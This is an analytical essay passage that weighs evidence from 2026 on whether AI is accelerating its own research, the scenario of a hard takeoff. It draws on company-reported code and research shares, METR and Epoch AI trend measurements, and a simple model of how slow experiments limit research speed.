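AI up to 2026 has looked more like the soft scenario. Several companies have similar systems, learn from one another's methods, and sell the results to millions of users. Hanson expected something like this in 2008, when he argued that information would leak between competitors. More's forecast of "a Surge, not a Singularity" also seems to fit, but he gave it neither a date nor a size, so it can't be counted as a correct prediction. None of this refutes a hard takeoff, which by definition begins only when AI has reached roughly human level, because progress could be slow until that point and still speed up sharply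 afterward.

The more useful evidence concerns AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

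These changes are large, but the companies reporting them are describing their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. The share of work done by AI is also not the same as the increase in speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends 40 per cent of her time writing code and an AI does 80 per cent of that instantly. She still has 68 per cent of her old workload, so she works about one and a half times as fast. To go much faster, she would need help choosing questions and judging results, and shorter waits for experiments.

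AI seems to be weaker at those parts. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they are a more independent check than a company's own figures.

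If AI research had become a self-sustaining loop, progress should speed up as AI does more of the work. Measurements disagree on whether it has. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete in half of their attempts. That length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later found that it had set some recent values up to 20 per cent too high, and its tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. The sharp rise in Claude's share of the work during 2026 had not visibly changed that trend.

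The steady rise resembles the scenario in which Vinge expected no Singularity, where each doubling of computing power adds the same small improvement. Companies have been multiplying the computing power they use, while the index has risen in roughly equal yearly steps. But 14 points near the top of the index might matter far more than 14 points lower down, especially if they include the ability to do research. Work that AI led in August 2026 also may not affect a finished model until 2027.

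The need for experiments may limit how fast research advances, even if AI becomes much better at it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher choosing which idea to test next. With probability *b* the researcher picks the best idea, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are useful. The chance of choosing a useful idea is then *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, a brilliant researcher with *b* = 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and an ordinary one with *b* = 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the brilliant one is nearly five times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage grows toward a limit of nine times, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

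Slow tests hold back even a researcher with perfect judgement. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. But the model's main conclusion is built into its assumptions, because intelligence affects only the choice of test. A clever scientist may also invent a faster test or work out the answer from old data. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work.

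AI research is mostly digital, but the limit still applies to some of it. A small change to a program takes seconds to test, while training a large new model can take months and many expensive chips. Companies have spent more on those chips while handing more research to AI, so faster progress alone would not show which change caused it. Better evidence that AI is speeding up its own improvement would be a company whose models improved faster after it gave them more of the research, while its staff and computing power stayed roughly constant.
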